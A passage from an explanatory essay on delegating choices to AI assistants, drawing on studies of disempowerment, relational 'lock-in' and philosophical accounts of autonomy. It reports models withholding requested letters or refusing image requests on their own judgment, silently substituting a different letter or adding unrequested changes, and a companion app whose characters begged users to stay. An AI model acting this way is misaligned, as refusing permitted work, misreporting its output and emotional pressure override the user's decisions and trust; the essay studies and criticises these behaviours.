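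These rates mostly measure exposure to a risk. Someone who asks an AI for help with a break-up message and sends one that says exactly what she means could still count as a case of action distortion. The rates could also miss someone who asks an AI to make one small decision every day for a year, because the study assessed each conversation separately.

A few conversations contained clearer evidence of harm. About 0.018% of all the conversations studied showed signs that a user had acted against their own values, and 0.048% that a user had adopted a false belief. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me". In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, people were more willing to delegate communication completely than any other kind of task, so this kind of regret may become more common.

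In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Ratings were below average when users showed signs, often expressions of regret, of having acted against their values, but stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs. Presumably, these users didn't know the beliefs were false.

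A company that relies on ratings to find these problems will therefore miss many of them. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores answers during training, and found that it neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged disempowering answers. They acknowledge that the ratings could also mean that people simply like to defer.

### When an assistant holds people to their past

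An assistant that remembers its user can get in her way when she changes her mind. Wei Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, uses the term "relational schema lock-in" for when an assistant lets its picture of the user override her current instruction without her authorisation. A flattering assistant makes the opposite mistake and gives too much weight to what she says now.

In one test, a simulated executive and a model spent ten rounds discussing the removal of an employee. The executive then asked the model for a letter or announcement that went against the position they had reached, such as an offer to reinstate the employee. Six models wrote the document in 197 of 270 runs. GPT-5.5 always wrote it, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in only 4 of 45 runs. When five of the models received the same requests without the earlier conversation, they wrote every document. About 36% of the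 documents written after the conversation contained changes nobody had requested, such as an added apology.

Yang then ran an experiment with 360 American adults to test how people respond. Participants managed an imaginary $10,000 investment in a start-up and worked with an assistant on a letter urging others to invest. After the scenario's lead investor withdrew $6,000, participants chose to withdraw too and asked the assistant for a letter cancelling their investment. The assistant followed one of six scripts. In one, it wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, without pointing out the change.

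| Assistant's response | Sent a cancellation letter | Sent a suspension letter | Said afterwards that they wanted to suspend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation letter | 88.3% | 0% | 43.3% |
| Asked whether they wanted its view first | 60.7% | 0% | 57.4% |
| Openly resisted | 59.6% | 0% | 59.6% |
| Questioned the decision in general terms | 55.0% | 0% | 56.7% |
| Questioned it by citing their own earlier reason | 46.8% | 0% | 64.5% |
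| Wrote a suspension letter instead | 11.7% | 75.0% | 70.0% |

Three-quarters of the people who received the wrong letter sent it, although the full text was on their screens. On average, they rated this assistant as no more inclined to question their decision than the one that had complied. Eleven of the 45 who sent the suspension letter said afterwards that they still wanted to cancel.

The experiment probably exaggerates how easily an assistant can overturn a firm decision. No real money was at stake, and the scenario supplied the reason to withdraw. Even when the assistant complied, 43% of participants later said they would rather suspend the investment, which means many of them had no firm decision to overturn. Participants also couldn't edit the letter themselves, though they could ask for changes or hold it back. The finding about attention is harder to dismiss, because people who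 delegate a letter often do so to avoid reading it closely.

### When it makes sense to defer

Joseph Raz's account of authority gives one reason why deference can be sensible. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that an authority is normally legitimate if people better follow the reasons that already apply to them by obeying it than by judging for themselves. He wrote mainly about political authority, but his test also suits an AI agent that picks an energy tariff. A customer has reasons to want a low price and no exit fee, whether or not she studies the market. If the agent compares two hundred tariffs accurately, she will probably get a better one by accepting its choice than by choosing herself.

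On Raz's account, the agent's choice should then replace her own weighing of the tariffs. The benefit comes from this replacement, because if she compared the tariffs again and overruled the agent whenever she disagreed, she would bring back the mistakes she wanted it to avoid.

Raz limited the argument to matters where deciding well is more important than deciding for oneself. That includes choosing an energy tariff but usually not writing a break-up message. An assistant may write a kinder and clearer message than the sender would, but the recipient wants to know what the sender thinks.

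An agent also has to pass Raz's test separately for each kind of task, and its user may be unable to tell whether it does. The shopping agents in earlier experiments responded sensibly to prices, but some also favoured products for their position on the page. *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini et al., 2024) argues that users are justified in trusting an assistant only if it is competent and aligned with their interests, and that they also need grounds to trust its developer. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel et al., 2024) includes society in the relationship between assistant, user and developer, so an assistant can also go wrong by favouring its user too much at other people's expense.

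Gerald Dworkin's account of autonomy starts from how a person wants to live. In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), he argued that more choice is not always better, because choosing takes time and makes people responsible for the result. He also thought that people can autonomously limit their own future choices, as Odysseus did when he ordered his crew to bind him to the mast and ignore his later pleas.

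Wei Yang found a modest modern equivalent among public reports from users. A programmer who wanted to learn a project's architecture told an assistant at the start not to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for complete code, the assistant declined, and the programmer was delighted. Like the models in the test about Alex, this assistant put an earlier position ahead of a new request, but in this case the user had told it to.

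Delegating a decision can meet one philosopher's standard for autonomy but not the other's. Someone who wholeheartedly lets a chatbot manage her finances by tarot may be autonomous by Dworkin's standard, but she is not acting well on her reasons. Conversely, if the suspension letter had been the better investment decision, sending it might have served participants' reasons, but those who missed the change had not decided to defer to the assistant.

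### What delegation can wear away

These arguments work best for a single decision to delegate, but years of delegating may change a person's preferences and abilities.

Philosophers call a preference adaptive if it has adjusted to the options a person has. Jon Elster's standard example is the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. An assistant could produce such preferences even without a sponsor. Suppose it always shows a reader ten novels, eight of them crime novels because most of her past purchases were. If she picked at random, about four in five of her new books would be crime novels. The assistant would treat them as further evidence that she prefers crime, and she might come to believe it too.

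Yang's experiment hints that an assistant's actions can change what people say they want. Of the 60 people who received the substituted letter, 42 said afterwards that they wanted to suspend the investment. If they had said this at the same rate as people whose assistant complied, the number would have been 26. The extra 16 may have read the letter and agreed with it, or they may have adjusted their aim to fit what they had just sent. Yang asked about their aims only afterwards, so the results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

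People's preferences also adapt to their friends and the cities they live in, and few people think this makes those preferences worthless. Such adaptation is more worrying when a person can't see what narrowed her options.

Delegation may also weaken the ability to choose. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that judgment, like muscle, improves only with use. Sharma and colleagues usefully narrow this concern, arguing that losing a skill matters only if the skill was part of seeing the world accurately, knowing what one values or acting on those values. Someone who relies on satellite navigation and can't steer by the stars has lost a skill, but she has no less control over her life. Losing the skill of comparing energy tariffs probably matters little for the same reason, but losing the ability to work out what to say to a friend she has hurt could matter, because that draws on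 her values.

The evidence that AI weakens judgment is less direct than the evidence on letters and ratings. Wheeler and colleagues cite a survey in which knowledge workers who had more confidence in AI reported putting less effort into critical thinking. The survey relied on self-reports, and putting in less effort does not prove that the workers had become less able to think critically. People rightly stop checking a calculator that is always correct, for example. To show a loss of judgment, researchers would have to test people without their assistants after months of use and compare them with similar people who had not used one.

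The most dependent users in the study of Claude asked it whether to shower or eat first. But many were already in distress, and someone in a crisis may need help with small decisions. Their conversations are evidence that extreme dependence exists, but they don't show that Claude caused it.

### Conditions for handing over a choice

Together, the arguments support five conditions for delegation that respects autonomy. The person should understand what she is handing over, be able to see why the agent chose as it did, and be free to end the arrangement. She should also reconsider it periodically and keep practising the kinds of decision that matter to her.

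A user needs more than a list of permissions to understand the scope of what she delegates. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, asked 31 people to try typical tasks on two commercial agents, Operator and Manus. Participants were generally impressed, but the agents' abilities did not always match participants' expectations. Newer agents can do more, which could make the problem worse, because a user who underestimates an agent may authorise more than she realises.

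Involving people in an agent's design may not solve this either. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* warns that participation may lead people to trust an agent too much. Limits that the software enforces are more dependable, because a price cap or a block on sending messages protects a user even if she has misjudged what the agent can do.

Yang's participants had the whole letter in front of them, so showing people an agent's work is not enough to reveal its reasons. Yang recommends that an assistant tell the user, separately from the document, about any important departure from the request and get explicit approval for it. Companies would have to do this without waiting for customers to ask, because only 3% of the written answers in Wheeler and colleagues' survey included a request for sources, reasoning or proof that the agent had done the task.

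Suppose an agent saves its user five hours a week by handling fifty errands that would each take her six minutes. If checking one properly takes four minutes, checking all fifty would use up three hours and twenty minutes of those five hours. She could instead spend forty minutes checking ten of them, the five that are most expensive or hardest to undo and five others chosen at random.

Random checks would catch a single mistake among the other 45 errands only one time in nine, but they are much better at revealing a pattern. If the agent favoured a partner company in a tenth of those errands, she would see about five examples in ten weeks. She could recognise them only if the agent also recorded the options it didn't choose.

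A user's freedom to leave an AI product depends on what support they would have without it. In Claude conversations with moderate or severe signs of dependence, about a quarter of the users had no working support from other people. They could close their accounts in a minute, but being able to do so is of little use to someone with no one else to rely on. Some products also make leaving harder. One person in Yang's collection of reports put off deleting a companion app after its characters cried and begged.

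A user should also be able to act differently than she has in the past without having to stop using the product. In 38 of its 45 runs in the test about Alex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 withheld the letter and asked the executive to explain or reconsider. A human assistant might reasonably ask once whether the employer was sure, but an assistant that withholds the letter until it gets a satisfactory answer is exercising a veto that nobody gave it.

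Prompts to reconsider can make people less likely to act. When Yang's assistant asked people whether they wanted its view before it wrote the letter, the share who sent one fell from 88% to 61%, about the same as when it openly resisted. Some of that fall may have been worthwhile, since people who hadn't settled on a decision had a reason to stop and think. About two-thirds of those who chose to hear the assistant's view ended up wanting to suspend the investment, compared with 42% of those who went straight ahead. However, the people who wanted advice may already have been less sure.

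Yang would reserve such pauses for high-stakes decisions. For routine errands, an agent could instead ask its user every few months to renew or change her standing instructions, when no purchase is pending. The experiment did not test this. But people who had used AI for a task wanted to delegate more of it, so an arrangement may grow through habit without anyone deciding that it should, which is a reason to try these periodic reviews.

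Practice is the hardest condition to build into a product because users may prefer to do without it. A student who wants the answers to an exercise will probably be happier with an assistant that supplies them. The programmer set a rule in advance, and an assistant could invite students to do the same. The assistant should not set the rule itself. In another of Yang's reports, an assistant decided that a user's repeated requests for images were procrastination and refused to help.

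People will want to practise different skills. A keen cook may plan her own weekly menu and delegate her investments, while her neighbour does the opposite, and neither is less autonomous for it. Personal relationships leave less room for such trade-offs. Someone who has an assistant write every difficult message to her sister may sincerely approve each one and still become less able to talk to her in person.
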